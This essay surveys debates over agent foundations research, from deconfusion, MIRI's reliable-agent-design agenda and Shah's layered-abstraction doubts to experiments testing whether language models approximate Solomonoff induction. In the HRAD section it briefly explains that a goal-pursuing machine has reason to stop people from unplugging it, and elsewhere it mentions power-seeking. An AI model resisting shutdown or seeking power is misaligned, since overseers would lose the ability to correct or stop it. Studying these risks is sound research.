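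Two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members with nothing left over. Suppose we add eight new objects to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can pair the new objects with 1 to 8, and each old number n with n + 8, so adding them hasn't changed the size. Subtracting infinity from infinity, however, has no single answer. If we remove all the even numbers, infinitely many numbers remain, but if we remove every number above 8, only eight remain. We therefore can't subtract infinity from both sides of an equation.

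Soares thought that early discussions of AI had been confused in a similar way. Some people argued that nothing can be dangerously more intelligent than a human, because humans can carry out any computation. This premise is roughly the easy half of the Church–Turing thesis, but it concerns what a person can calculate eventually, and danger depends a good deal on speed. If a machine takes a trillion steps a second and a person takes one, the person needs about 32,000 years to follow one second of the machine's work. Clearing up the confusion required distinguishing what a person can compute from how fast they can compute it, not new mathematics.

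Deconfusion covers more than explication, because people sometimes resolve a confusion by realising that the question made no sense, rather than by finding a new definition. This fits with Demski saying that he worked on decision theory because he was still confused about it.

It's harder to say when anyone has succeeded. Cantor's pairing method passed a public test, since people who use it get the same answers. But even very careful thinkers can feel that an idea is clear when it isn't. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what seemed to be obvious principles about collections. In 1902, when the second volume of this work was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the collection of all collections that don't contain themselves, which would contain itself if and only if it didn't. Frege's system was at least exact enough for Russell to find this contradiction.

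### Models as fables

Economists have often had to explain why they study agents that don't exist. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein sees little difference between a model and a fable. Both describe an imaginary situation from which people may learn something about their own. Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues defended a similar view in *Economic Models as Analogies* (2014). They argue that much of what economists know consists of cases rather than general rules. A model is a theoretical case, and an economist can compare a real problem with it, just as she might compare the problem with a past recession or the result of an experiment. This would explain why economists keep using models whose assumptions psychologists have shown to be false.

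In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, buyers can't tell good cars from bad. Suppose cars are worth anything from nothing to 10,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of 6,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than 6,000 to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 3,000 to its owner and 4,500 to a buyer, so nobody buys. The same happens at every other price, because the average car on offer is never worth more than three-quarters of the price to a buyer. No real market is this simple, but someone who knows the model will look for the same problem in health insurance, where customers know more about their health than the insurer does.

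Newcomb's problem can serve the same purpose. Hardly anyone will meet its predictor, but suppose a traveller is stranded in a desert, and a driver who is good at reading faces will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $100 on arrival. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing. But if he is the sort of person who wouldn't pay, she sees it and leaves him in the desert. Anyone who has thought about Newcomb's problem will recognise the difficulty, because in both cases somebody acts on a prediction of a choice before the choice is made.

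This seems a fair account of what much of decision theory has achieved, and it doesn't require the idealised agent to be approximately real. But it gives up a lot, because a fable has no error term and two fables may suggest opposite conclusions about the same case. An economist who relies on a fable can check her advice against what happens to prices. Researchers who want a guarantee about a powerful machine need the theorem to be true of that machine, not just of an agent that resembles it.

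### Thinking-studies

Kaarel, another of Altair's readers, objected that asking what kind of thing a "theory of agents" will be wrongly assumes that there will be one. Kaarel prefers to talk about "thinking-studies", a rich field that has existed for centuries and includes Pascal's work on probability, Darwin's on evolution, Gödel's on logic, Turing's on computation, Wittgenstein's on language and Noam Chomsky's on grammar. Kaarel expects the field to gain new methods, as medicine did when doctors adopted statistics, and new branches that nobody can yet imagine. In Kaarel's view, people will more or less settle some of its questions, but others will need endless investigation, and there will be no final theory.

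Kaarel writes on a profile page, under the name kaarelh, that there is probably no upper limit to any rich skill of thinking. If there are always better ways to think, no finished theory could describe them all. Mathematics has continued despite a similar limit. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent list of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could write out leaves some true statements unproved.

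The proposal is a useful correction to the idea that the field must either discover an equivalent of Newtonian mechanics or fail. But it doesn't help much with Altair's immediate difficulty, because someone who wants to prove a theorem about corrigible agents still has to choose a definition. An open-ended field can also contain settled concepts. The Church–Turing thesis more or less settled what a computable function is, and people have kept asking new questions about computation in the 90 years since.

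### A field that stayed mixed

Computer scientists have never agreed about what kind of field they work in. In 1967 Allen Newell, Alan Perlis and Herbert Simon wrote to *Science* to defend the name "computer science". They argued that there can be a science of any phenomena, and that computers are phenomena. Newell and Simon later called each new machine an experiment. Tony Hoare sided with the mathematicians in 1969, arguing that anyone can in principle deduce everything a program will do from its text. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360, thought the field was a kind of engineering because its members study things in order to build them. The programmer Paul Graham wrote that there was "no such thing" as computer science. He saw a range of people, with mathematicians at one end, people doing something like the natural history of computers in the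 middle, and hackers, who use computers as a medium like paint, at the other end.

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer attacked the mathematicians' claim, arguing that a proof about a program's text can't guarantee what a physical machine will do. Many computer scientists wrote in to protest, though Donald Knuth had already warned the recipients of one of his programs that he had proved it correct but hadn't tried it.

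Binary search shows how both sides can be right. To find a name in a sorted list, the program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats. Jon Bentley published a proof in the 1980s that the method works. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that the version in Java's standard library had contained a fault for about nine years. It found the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. Java's ordinary whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647. If the ends are at positions 1.2 billion and 1.4 billion, the sum exceeds that limit and wraps round to a negative number, which crashes the program. The proof was correct for numbers without an upper limit. Once someone knew about the fault, a programmer could fix it by adding half the difference between the positions to the lower one, and a mathematician could prove that the new version stays within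 the limit.

A field can make progress for decades without a shared method. One writer on agent foundations observes that even "computation" means different things at different levels. It can mean what any Turing machine could do, how many steps a problem takes, which problems anyone can solve in practice in our universe, or what happens in a particular chip. People who work at one level can ignore much of the work at the others.

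People who study programs can pass results to one another because they can usually tell when they are discussing the same program. Bentley's proof, the crash Bloch reported and the repair all concerned binary search. Thornley, however, writes about agents with gaps in their preferences, Cifuentes about agents that press a red or blue button and then wander at random, and Mazeika about language models choosing between A and B. It's much less clear that a result about one of these is also a result about the others.

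## Can the research be tested like a natural science?

At least for now, Altair doesn't expect anything he could run to expose the faults in his work the way a crash in a running program exposed the fault in Java's binary search. In *Agent foundations*, he says people who ask about his experiments might as well ask why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He reads mathematics books, paces around and tries to prove theorems. The closest he comes to an experiment is searching for papers on the same ideas or trying out his thoughts on other researchers.

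He gives three reasons. First, powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks they would be so dangerous by default that nobody should build one just to learn from it. Second, existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. Third, he thinks researchers already have enough information about agents but don't yet understand it.

He supports the last reason by contrasting his work with normal science, in which people observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, he argues, people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules by which networks learn, but want to know what will happen. For example, they want to know how many AI systems will undergo instrumental convergence, which means seeking the same useful things, such as money or computing power, whatever their final goals.

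Experiments are still necessary despite that contrast. Engineers have known the equations for the flow of air since the 1840s, but they still test model aircraft in wind tunnels because nobody can solve the equations exactly for a whole aircraft. Similarly, the way a network learns determines what it will do once trained, but people usually have to train it to find out.

Altair later said that critics had read too much into his remarks. He had used "experiments" to mean things like running PyTorch, a program for training neural networks, not every kind of contact with reality. He checks his assumptions against what he knows of the world, and he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This aim is much more ordinary for a science than the original post suggests. But it is hard to combine with his second reason, because a theory can only make testable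 predictions about current systems if those systems display at least some of what the theory describes.

### Are there still no agents to study?

When Altair wrote his post in August 2025, the best AI agents could finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a few hours. The best agents can now handle much longer jobs, choosing their own steps, using other software and recovering from many of their own mistakes.

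Despite this, his second reason still holds if the phenomenon he means is a machine that could overpower anyone who tried to control it. But he told one critic that he wanted to understand agency in general, and today's systems display a good deal of agency.

Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that heads for the same few states despite disturbances. This definition suggests an experiment. A researcher could ask a coding agent to repair a program, delete one of its files halfway through, and count how often the agent still succeeds. She could then try other disturbances, such as a broken tool or a misleading note from a colleague. If the agent nearly always recovers from deleted files but is easily misled by notes, a definition that treats all disturbances alike has left out something important. Such a result could help Altair with his main difficulty, choosing the right mathematical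 objects, though it wouldn't prove any theorem.

### The critic's dilemma

Altair's anonymous critic thought that scientists often study things nobody has yet produced. For instance, they search for a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature by testing the materials they have. Researchers who want to understand powerful agents can likewise study humans, who are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and AI models, which are easy to question repeatedly.

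The critic then argued that if a theory of agents applies to humans or current models, people can test it on them. If it applies to neither, its supporters must think that it starts to apply somewhere above the human level. In that case it may not apply to the first powerful AI systems either, which matter most for safety. The critic quoted Nate Soares, the former head of MIRI, who expected the first minds that people build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal.

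A defender could answer that some theories become accurate only in extreme conditions. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and it works better as the gas gets thinner. But chemists know this because they measured the law's error at many pressures and found that it shrank as the pressure fell. To defend a theory of ideal agents in the same way, researchers would have to show that its errors shrink as agents become more capable. They would have to measure agents that aren't ideal, as in the tests of whether larger language models have more consistent preferences. So even this answer requires the kind of experiment that Altair doesn't expect to need.

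The critic's general worry was that for every model that captures the essence of a complicated system, a great many similar-looking ones don't. This seems right, and it applies most strongly to a young field, where researchers haven't yet ruled out many of the bad models.

### Theory from the armchair in physics

Galileo provides the simplest case on aysja's list of discoveries made largely by thinking. Aristotle's followers believed that heavy things fall faster than light ones. If that were true, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Galileo could therefore show, without an experiment, that the belief contradicts itself.

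But the argument doesn't establish how fast things fall. To learn that, Galileo rolled balls down a slope and timed them. He found that the distance grows with the square of the time, so a ball rolls four times as far in two seconds as in one.

Rolf Landauer's work, also on aysja's list, led to an exact number. In 1961 he argued from the laws of heat that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 physicists made a one-bit memory from a microscopic bead that they moved between two positions with a laser. They found that the heat from erasing it approached Landauer's limit but did not fall below it.

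The critic thought that admirers of this kind of work make too much of one story about Einstein. His general theory of relativity predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the figure calculated from Newton's theory. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and the results favoured Einstein. When someone asked what he would have said if they hadn't, he replied that he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. He had some reason for confidence, though. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc a century more than Newton's theory could explain, and in 1915 Einstein found that his equations gave that figure.

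People tell fewer stories about elegant theories that failed than about those that succeeded. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, suggested that atoms are knotted rings of swirling ether, the invisible fluid that was supposed to carry light. Each element would be a different knot, and atoms would last forever because a ring in a perfect fluid can't come undone. His friend Peter Guthrie Tait began to list all the possible knots. The ether doesn't exist and atoms aren't knots, but Tait's lists helped to found knot theory, which is still an active branch of mathematics. A theory of agents could likewise have correct theorems but no agents that fit them.

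Aysja accepted that most armchair theories fail, but pointed out that most experiments fail too. Counting failures therefore doesn't show which approach is better, especially if the rare successes of pure thought are very valuable. The critic replied that a failed experiment at least rules out a wrong idea, and that the theories on aysja's list had needed such tests too.

Both of them seem to be right about different stages of the work. Thinking can produce a good theory, and an experiment at the wrong moment may waste time. But the physicists on the list eventually made claims that a measurement could have refuted. Three years without such a claim isn't unusual, since Einstein spent about eight on general relativity, but the successes of physics can't yet be used to support this theory.

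### String theory

Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, with the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's criticisms of that field in mind. He thought both fields have chosen subjects that experiments can't reach. String theorists study the energies of the very early universe, and agent foundations researchers study idealised superintelligent systems. In his view, both groups use real particles or real people mainly as something to fit their theories to afterwards.

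Altair called this a misconception, because he was trying to understand agency in general, not idealised superintelligent systems. Showell said he had described the method, not the goal, and asked to see any predictions about current systems. Altair replied that neither he nor most of the field used that method, but he had no predictions to offer yet.

String theory is much further out of reach of experiments than the study of idealised rational agents. The energy at which strings should become obvious is about a million billion times that of the collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, and nobody knows how to close that gap. People who study agents can rent a fairly capable one for a few dollars, so they have much better prospects of testing their theories than string theorists do, and less excuse for leaving them untested.

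String theorists have one advantage, which is that any version of their theory has to reproduce the particles and forces physicists have already measured. Another reader explained that many versions contain roughly the right particles along with others that nobody has seen, and that the real test is whether a version gives the right masses. The calculations are hard, but physicists already know what the answers should be. Theories of agents have no comparable list of measured facts that they all have to reproduce.

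### Cosmology and the first reactor

Altair prefers to compare the research to cosmology and nuclear physics. Cosmologists have built a precise theory of the origin of the universe without being able to intervene in it, and nuclear physicists got reactions and explosions mostly right on the first attempt.

Cosmologists can't experiment on the universe, but they have an enormous number of observations. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted that faint radiation left over from the hot early universe should still fill space, at about 5 degrees above absolute zero. In the mid-1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found it with a radio antenna, at roughly 3 degrees. Cosmology therefore shows that a science can test its predictions without experiments when it has observations to check them against.

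The nuclear example supports the critic more than it supports Altair. In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, and the number of neutrons is multiplied by a factor k each generation. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and one neutron from outside produces 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, which is 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built many small piles of uranium and graphite that couldn't sustain a reaction, and measured the neutrons in each. In Chicago in 1942, they kept measuring as they added layers to a larger pile. By plotting the inverse of the neutron count, which falls to zero as k approaches 1, they could predict almost exactly which layer would start a lasting reaction.

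Fermi's team got the first reactor right by carefully testing piles too weak to be reactors. Researchers could test today's AI agents, which fall short of ideal rationality, in the same way if they can find a quantity that changes as smoothly as the one Fermi measured.

Physicists also made serious mistakes when they relied on an untested assumption. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million. They had underestimated the yield because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout injured islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Altair's "mostly" allows for this case, but he fears a technology where a single mistake could be fatal.

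### Ants and highways

Mateusz Bagiński at first thought that people should test any surprising theorem about a class of agents that includes humans by checking it on humans. Altair's post persuaded him that experiments might be unnecessary, but he wasn't sure, because agents might be like complex systems whose behaviour often can't be worked out without simulating or observing it.

Langton's ant, which the computer scientist Chris Langton devised in 1986, is a very simple system of this kind. An imaginary ant stands on an endless grid of white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then switches the colour of the square and steps forward. For about 10,000 steps it makes an irregular pattern. Then it starts to repeat a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away diagonally for ever, leaving a regular "highway".

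Mathematicians have proved that the ant can never stay within a limited area. Nobody has proved that it must build a highway from every starting pattern with finitely many black squares, although it has done so in every case tried so far. Someone who knew the rules perfectly but never ran the program would probably not have guessed that the highway existed. This is a good reason to doubt Altair's claim that knowing the laws of AI systems makes further data unnecessary. It also suggests that the best comparison depends on the question. Like the proof about the ant, a theorem might show that every capable agent has some property, but only observation shows how many agents will seek power.

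### A prediction about language models

Cole Wyeth, another of Altair's readers, reported a prediction about in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt without any change to its weights. Given "3 → 6, 5 → 10, 8 →", for instance, a model will probably continue with 16. Some researchers think this process approximates Solomonoff induction, and Wan and Mei (2025) offer a theoretical argument for such a view in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. Wyeth predicted that if in-context learning does approximate Solomonoff induction, models trained only on text should be reasonably good at predicting the output of random computer programs.

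Wyeth describes his test in *LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction* (2025), and says it was a one-week project that he wrote up in some haste. The test reverses an earlier experiment from *Learning Universal Predictors*, in which Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of random programs to see whether the networks would become general predictors. Wyeth adapted their program generator to produce 10,000 sequences of 0s and 1s, and gave these to several sizes of GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. He ignored any prediction other than 0 or 1.

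He compared GPT-2 with a network that he had trained on the program outputs, for 52,000 steps instead of the 500,000 in the earlier work. He also compared it with Markov models, which are statistical models that predict each symbol from the few symbols before it. All the GPT-2 models easily beat the Markov models, and the specially trained network did only slightly better than GPT-2. Larger versions of GPT-2 were not consistently better than smaller ones, though they seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences.

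The prediction could have failed, so the result gives the theory some support. But Wyeth didn't say beforehand how good "reasonably well" had to be, and people with different theories would have expected much the same result. Short random programs often produce repetitive output, such as 011011011, so anyone who thought that language models merely notice repetition and continue it would also have expected them to beat a Markov model with a short memory. One reader of Wyeth's post argued that even a learner that guessed at random among hypotheses in some expressive language until one fitted would show a similar pattern, because simple hypotheses can be written in more ways.

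Wyeth said it was unclear whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work on this task. He later called the evidence very loose and said he was working on a better example.

### Training on random computation

Wyeth also cited Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), which asks whether training on random computation helps with real text. Bloem starts from the old joke that a monkey hitting typewriter keys would eventually produce the works of Shakespeare. A monkey at a computer would produce them sooner, because it only has to type a program that prints them. Passing random characters through a computer therefore gives them structure, and Bloem suggests that some of this structure also occurs in real data.

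He produced such data by feeding noise through small neural networks with random weights, often passing the output through another random network. He then trained language models of four sizes on about 20 million of the resulting sequences, each 512 characters long. None of the models had seen any real text. He tested them on Wikipedia, a German book, computer code and simple artificial patterns. He compared them with the best Markov model that looked at no more than five previous characters and learned from the same passage.

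A model that guesses blindly among 256 characters needs 8 bits per character. Bloem's models did much better than that on every test. On the real texts they also beat the Markov model, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones. When he trained one of them further on Wikipedia or on the code of the Linux operating system, it reached about the same final accuracy as a new model, but needed roughly a million fewer sequences. That doesn't count the 20 million artificial sequences it had already been trained on, so the method reduces the total amount of training only if people reuse the model for many tasks.

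The results on artificial patterns are more revealing. One pattern consists of six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse, such as 110100 001011. Half of the characters are completely predictable, so an ideal predictor needs only half a bit per character on average, and the program that generates the pattern is very short. A Solomonoff inductor would soon learn it, but Bloem's models didn't. They did no better than the Markov model on most of the artificial patterns. Bloem acknowledges that a truly universal model should solve such tasks easily, and that calling his models "universal" is a slight overstatement.

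A rival explanation is that a model benefits from any large and varied supply of patterns, whether or not it resembles Solomonoff's ideal. Bloem mentions that other researchers have usefully trained image models on fractals or on the frames of a single long video. He also tried random programs of the kind Grau-Moya and colleagues had used, and suggests that random neural networks may suit natural language better.

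Researchers are now pursuing both ideas. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) generates training data with a tiny programming language that can, in principle, express any computable process. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) draws each training sequence from a new artificial language with its own random rules. Researchers could compare the two kinds of data using the same amount of computation. If the artificial languages worked just as well on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, the theory of universal prediction would have added little to the practical advice to use varied data.

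### A stricter test

Wyeth measured how well models predict. A stricter test is whether their probabilities match those Solomonoff's method would give. Nobody can calculate those exactly, but Ozelim and Zenil (2026) calculated a limited version in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. They used a programming language with only five instructions and ran all 86 million valid programs up to 13 instructions long.

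After each example, they discarded the programs that didn't fit and added up the weights of the rest. Suppose three programs fit the examples so far. The shortest has a weight of 1/8 and outputs 0 next, while the other two have weights of 1/16 each and output 1. Each output has a total weight of 1/8, so the probability of 0 is 1/2. If another example rules out one of the longer programs, the probability of 0 rises to 2/3.

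Researchers tested models ranging from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and scored their predictions from 0 to 1. A perfect match with the calculated probabilities scores 1, and a predictor that always treats 0, 1 and "end of output" as equally likely scores 0.5. Of the 46 models whose probabilities the researchers could read, 45 scored below 0.5. The models still answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol got 86% right but scored only 0.33. Larger models did not match the calculated probabilities any better than smaller ones.

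A model can choose answers well even when its probabilities are badly wrong, because it only has to rank the right answer as most likely. If the evidence makes 0 slightly more likely than 1, a model that gives 0 a probability of 99% chooses the same answer as the ideal predictor, but its probability is far too high.

The mistakes also bear on the rival explanation. About 41% of the wrong answers were exact copies of an output in the examples, and the share was 70% after eight examples. One would expect such copying from a system that continues familiar patterns. Only 2.8% of the wrong answers matched the answer that the calculated probabilities favoured. Models also lost about one correct answer for every two they gained.

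Even so, the test can't show that the models reason badly. Ozelim and Zenil told the models that a fixed program had produced the examples, but not which programming language it used or how they had weighted the programs. A different language would favour different programs, and the choice makes a large difference when programs are this short. Most of the mismatch came from predicting when the output would end. Chat models may have picked up habits about when to stop from conversations, and the researchers' own calculation was often wrong about this because they had left out very short outputs. But when the researchers looked only at the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 runs still did worse than blind guessing by their measure.

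In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), Zenil's group reports a second test that depends less on the choice of programming language. Suppose a predictor is a weighted mixture of many simpler ones and gives one of them a weight of 1/10. It then assigns any sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the simpler predictor does. Its total error in bits can therefore exceed the simpler predictor's by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32, however long the sequence is.

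Solomonoff induction is a mixture of this sort. The researchers chose a basic predictor that only counts symbols, and compared it with 26 versions of language models. After 24 symbols, the best was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128, so none stayed within the limit of about 3.3 bits. But that limit assumes the mixture gives the basic predictor a weight of 1/10, which was the researchers' choice. Over 256 symbols, the best three levelled off 7 to 13 bits behind, as a true mixture would if it gave the basic predictor a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192. Others kept falling further behind, which is much harder to reconcile with the theory.

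Both studies come from the same group, which promotes program search as a better route to AI, so independent replication would be useful. They don't contradict Wyeth's result, because a model can beat a Markov model and still be far from the ideal. But they make it hard to maintain that language models approximate Solomonoff induction in any precise sense. Zenil and colleagues also point out that Wan and Mei assume, in the later version of their argument, that the prior they construct is already close to Solomonoff's. If so, the argument can't replace an experiment.

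### How close is close enough?

No computer can match Solomonoff induction on every sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument that shows why. For any prediction program, one can build a sequence whose next symbol is 0 whenever the program gives 1 the higher probability, and 1 otherwise. Another program can easily produce this sequence, yet the predictor is wrong at every step. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg generalises the argument to show that Solomonoff's approach doesn't achieve the kind of universality it aims at, and he questions whether it is a suitable ideal for machine learning.

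So the claim about language models can be tested only if somebody specifies how close they should be to Solomonoff induction, and on which sequences. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, says that earlier work comparing the two doesn't guarantee that any model in use is close enough. His mathematics shows why specifying only the average closeness isn't enough.

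He builds on a result by Li and Teng. Suppose a predictor comes within η bits of the ideal on average, over all the environments it might meet. In an environment to which the ideal gives a prior probability of w, its total error is then at most roughly

log₂(1/w) + η/w

if we leave out a constant factor. Let η be 0.01, which is very good on average. If w is one in a thousand, the two terms are about 10 each. If w is one in a million, the first is only 20 but the second is 10,000. The first term is the price that even the ideal predictor pays for having to learn. The second comes from the approximation, which can be excellent overall and terrible in rare environments. Li and Teng proved that for infinitely many environments the errors really do grow this fast.

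Suwandi extends this to agents that act on their predictions. Such an agent may choose a course of action because its model is too optimistic about it, and so end up in situations where the model is least reliable. If the agent reaches some situation 100 times as often as it appears in the training data, the second term can grow by another factor of 100, to a million in the example. If the situation never appears in the training data, there is no such limit.

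A researcher could check this on a small scale by training a predictor on a known mixture of environments, letting an agent plan with it, and measuring the errors in the rare environments. Wyeth's experiment couldn't have found these errors because he averaged over sequences that a random program generator produces often.

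## Can engineers build on its results?

An engineer can use a theory that is wrong in places if she knows roughly where it fails and by how much. Suwandi's result shows that this can be hard to know for Solomonoff induction, because an approximation that is excellent on average may be terrible in rare environments. But approximating an ideal predictor is only one way this research might help people build safe machines.

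*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) as a search for an agent architecture that will reliably pursue a set of objectives on its own. Researchers would have to know how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. This sounds like a plan to specify a machine. At other times, MIRI's researchers have described the same work as a way to become less confused, and critics have sometimes attacked one version while the researchers defended the other.

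riceissa (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, tried to separate the versions. In the least demanding one, the research makes people less confused about reasoning, and it doesn't matter if no exact theory comes out of it. In another, it produces a theory exact enough to build an agent from. In the most demanding one, it produces a theory that predicts roughly what any given agent will do, however its makers built it.

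Issa Rice, who wrote the post, later developed it into a paper with David Manheim that adds a fourth argument, "incidental utility", which claims only that HRAD is of some use for AI safety. For example, Wei Dai thought that studying decision theory helps people see how an AI with a faulty way of making decisions might go wrong. This argument is easier to defend than the others, but it can still be disputed. Dai himself worried that the research might do more harm than good by helping people build powerful AI sooner, and gave this as a reason for giving up his own work on decision theory. The argument is also less useful to a funder who has to choose between HRAD and something else.

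Supporters use the other three arguments to make a much bigger claim, that HRAD is the most important technical research in AI safety. riceissa writes this claim as "A and (B or (C and D) or E)". A is that more direct work on making machine learning safe isn't promising. B is that even an inexact theory of rationality would help. C is that an exact theory exists, and D is that it would help. E is that some theory can predict arbitrary agents. A supporter needs A and only one of B, C with D, or E. A critic can accept B, C, D and E and still reject the claim because she thinks the more direct work is promising.

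### Less confusion, one design, or every agent

Supporters of the first route expect a better understanding of reasoning to make faults in AI systems easier to avoid, detect and repair. Soares expected a basic understanding of, say, how an agent should reason about choices it doesn't make to help with many faults at once, and he didn't match each research problem to a particular fault. Yudkowsky predicted that anything people could use in a real system would have a very simple core, which might take three paragraphs to explain. His example was causal models, where the basic idea is simple but Judea Pearl had many complicated things to prove about it.

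One objection is that HRAD isn't the only way to clear up confusion, since people also do it by studying existing AI models or human psychology. Shah made another objection, that an inexact theory may be too remote from real systems to be useful, but he allowed for exceptions. For example, a machine that is pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. This can be explained without equations, and people who said they could just unplug a misbehaving AI had overlooked it. Shah thought it important that someone had pointed this out, but he didn't think that most HRAD was so directly about AI safety.

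The second route requires only one good design, which needn't resemble the neural networks that everyone else is building. Yudkowsky once wrote that creating a general AI would require enough mastery of rationality to build "a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands". Critics question whether researchers can find a usable theory in time. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, seems to have thought that good reasoning is messy in its details, in which case there may be no exact theory to find. If there is one, a machine that followed it might need too much computing power to be practical. Other people could also build powerful AI before the theory is ready.

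Wentworth is the main advocate of the third route. He wants a theory that can analyse the behaviour of any agent, including one trained by machine learning. Rob Bensinger of MIRI didn't expect to have such a theory while such agents were still new, when people would need it most.

Kosoy thought this aim too ambitious and cited a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It implies that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a certain way. Suppose a checker could determine whether any program will ever print the word "attack". We could take any program, remove its printing instructions, and make it print "attack" when it finishes. The checker's result would then show whether the program ever finishes, and no method can determine that for every program.

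Kosoy also argued that it takes a powerful predictor to predict a powerful agent. Anyone who could predict every move of a champion chess program could play as well as the program. The predictor must therefore be about as good at chess, or make up for being worse with far more computing power. A reader objected that people can often tell what a program will do without running it. Kosoy agreed that people can predict some of a program's properties, and she hoped that safety would be one of them.

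These are good objections to a theory that predicts every choice of every agent, but Wentworth wants something looser. He compares his aim with statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of heat and gases in terms of molecules. Physicists could in principle calculate the pressure in a tyre from quantum mechanics, but there are far too many molecules to do so in practice, so they need a theory about averages. A theory of agents might be predictive in the same way. Rice's theorem doesn't rule that out, though it suggests that the theory will have to leave out some agents.

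### Shah's layers

Shah's main doubt is about the distance between this research and the machines people build. People make complicated things in layers, and whoever works on one layer relies on those below without thinking about them. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can assume that the answer will be the sum of the two numbers. In C, she has to remember that the sum may be too large for the space available to store it. This fault crashed Java's binary search. Programmers call a layer "leaky" when they have to think about what is underneath it.

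A search engine depends on an enormous stack of these layers. At the bottom are logic gates, the tiny circuits that combine 0s and 1s, and nobody could explain how the search engine works from those alone. Shah thinks people can build such tall stacks only because each layer does almost exactly what the next one requires. A less exact theory is still useful for conclusions that take only a few steps to reach. For example, the theory of evolution suggests that resistant bacteria will spread if doctors prescribe too many antibiotics. That takes one step of reasoning, and Shah doubts that anyone could reason many steps further with such a theory.

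To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a system works only if three layers all hold, and that the layers fail independently. If each holds 90% of the time, the system works about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). If each holds 99.9% of the time, it works about 99.7% of the time. These figures are invented.

*Something like realism about rationality* breaks Shah's argument into three premises:

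- It is very hard to use inexact theories to build things two or more levels above them.
- Real general AI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of rationality.
- Those theories will always be inexact.

Shah was only weakly confident in all this. For the second premise, he had in mind a route from MIRI's theory to machine learning, and from there to a powerful AI. riceissa calls these steps levels of "indirection" because machine learning isn't built on MIRI's theory the way a program is built on a chip. In both cases, each extra step is another place where the help can fail to get through.

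The wiki page suggests that Demski would deny the third premise, while Soares and Yudkowsky would be more likely to deny the first. It also proposes a fourth premise, that even an exact theory is hard to apply to AI systems built without it. This premise makes the argument harder to answer. Demski may be right that people will one day know how to build an agent from first principles, but today's most capable systems are neural networks that nobody derived from a theory of rational agents.

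Demski replied that builders can be confident without an exact model of everything. People who design secure computer systems look for an argument that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than trying to predict exactly what an attacker will do. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that it is hard even to state them if the theory is a level or more away from that system. He conceded that MIRI's approach would look better if AI systems were going to improve in a sudden jump, because people would then have to get everything right beforehand, with less evidence from experiments.

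### Building with parts that fail

Filan thought Shah underrated inexact theories. Theories of management are much less exact than physics, but he recalled evidence that management advice had substantially raised the productivity of companies in developing countries. Shah agreed the advice was worth having, but said it was only one level above the theory.

Filan's better reply is that people could build on a theory of rationality if it were mathematical and came with a limit on how wrong it could be. Similarly, a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because the people who designed the layers above allowed for a certain number of failures.

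If three layers each hold 90% of the time, all three hold together about 73% of the time. If engineers can put three copies of the relevant part into each layer and use the majority answer, each layer holds 97.2% of the time, and all three hold together about 92% of the time. With five copies in each layer, all three hold together about 97% of the time.

But taking a vote among the copies only helps if they fail separately, because copies that contain the same mistake will all give the same wrong answer. Filan recognised this. One of his examples was a market, which economists can model fairly well even though individual buyers are sometimes irrational, provided the buyers' mistakes are uncorrelated. A false assumption in a theory of agents seems more likely to produce correlated mistakes, because it would affect every part that engineers designed with the theory. Filan also accepted that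 the more levels people want to add, the more exact the lowest ones should be.

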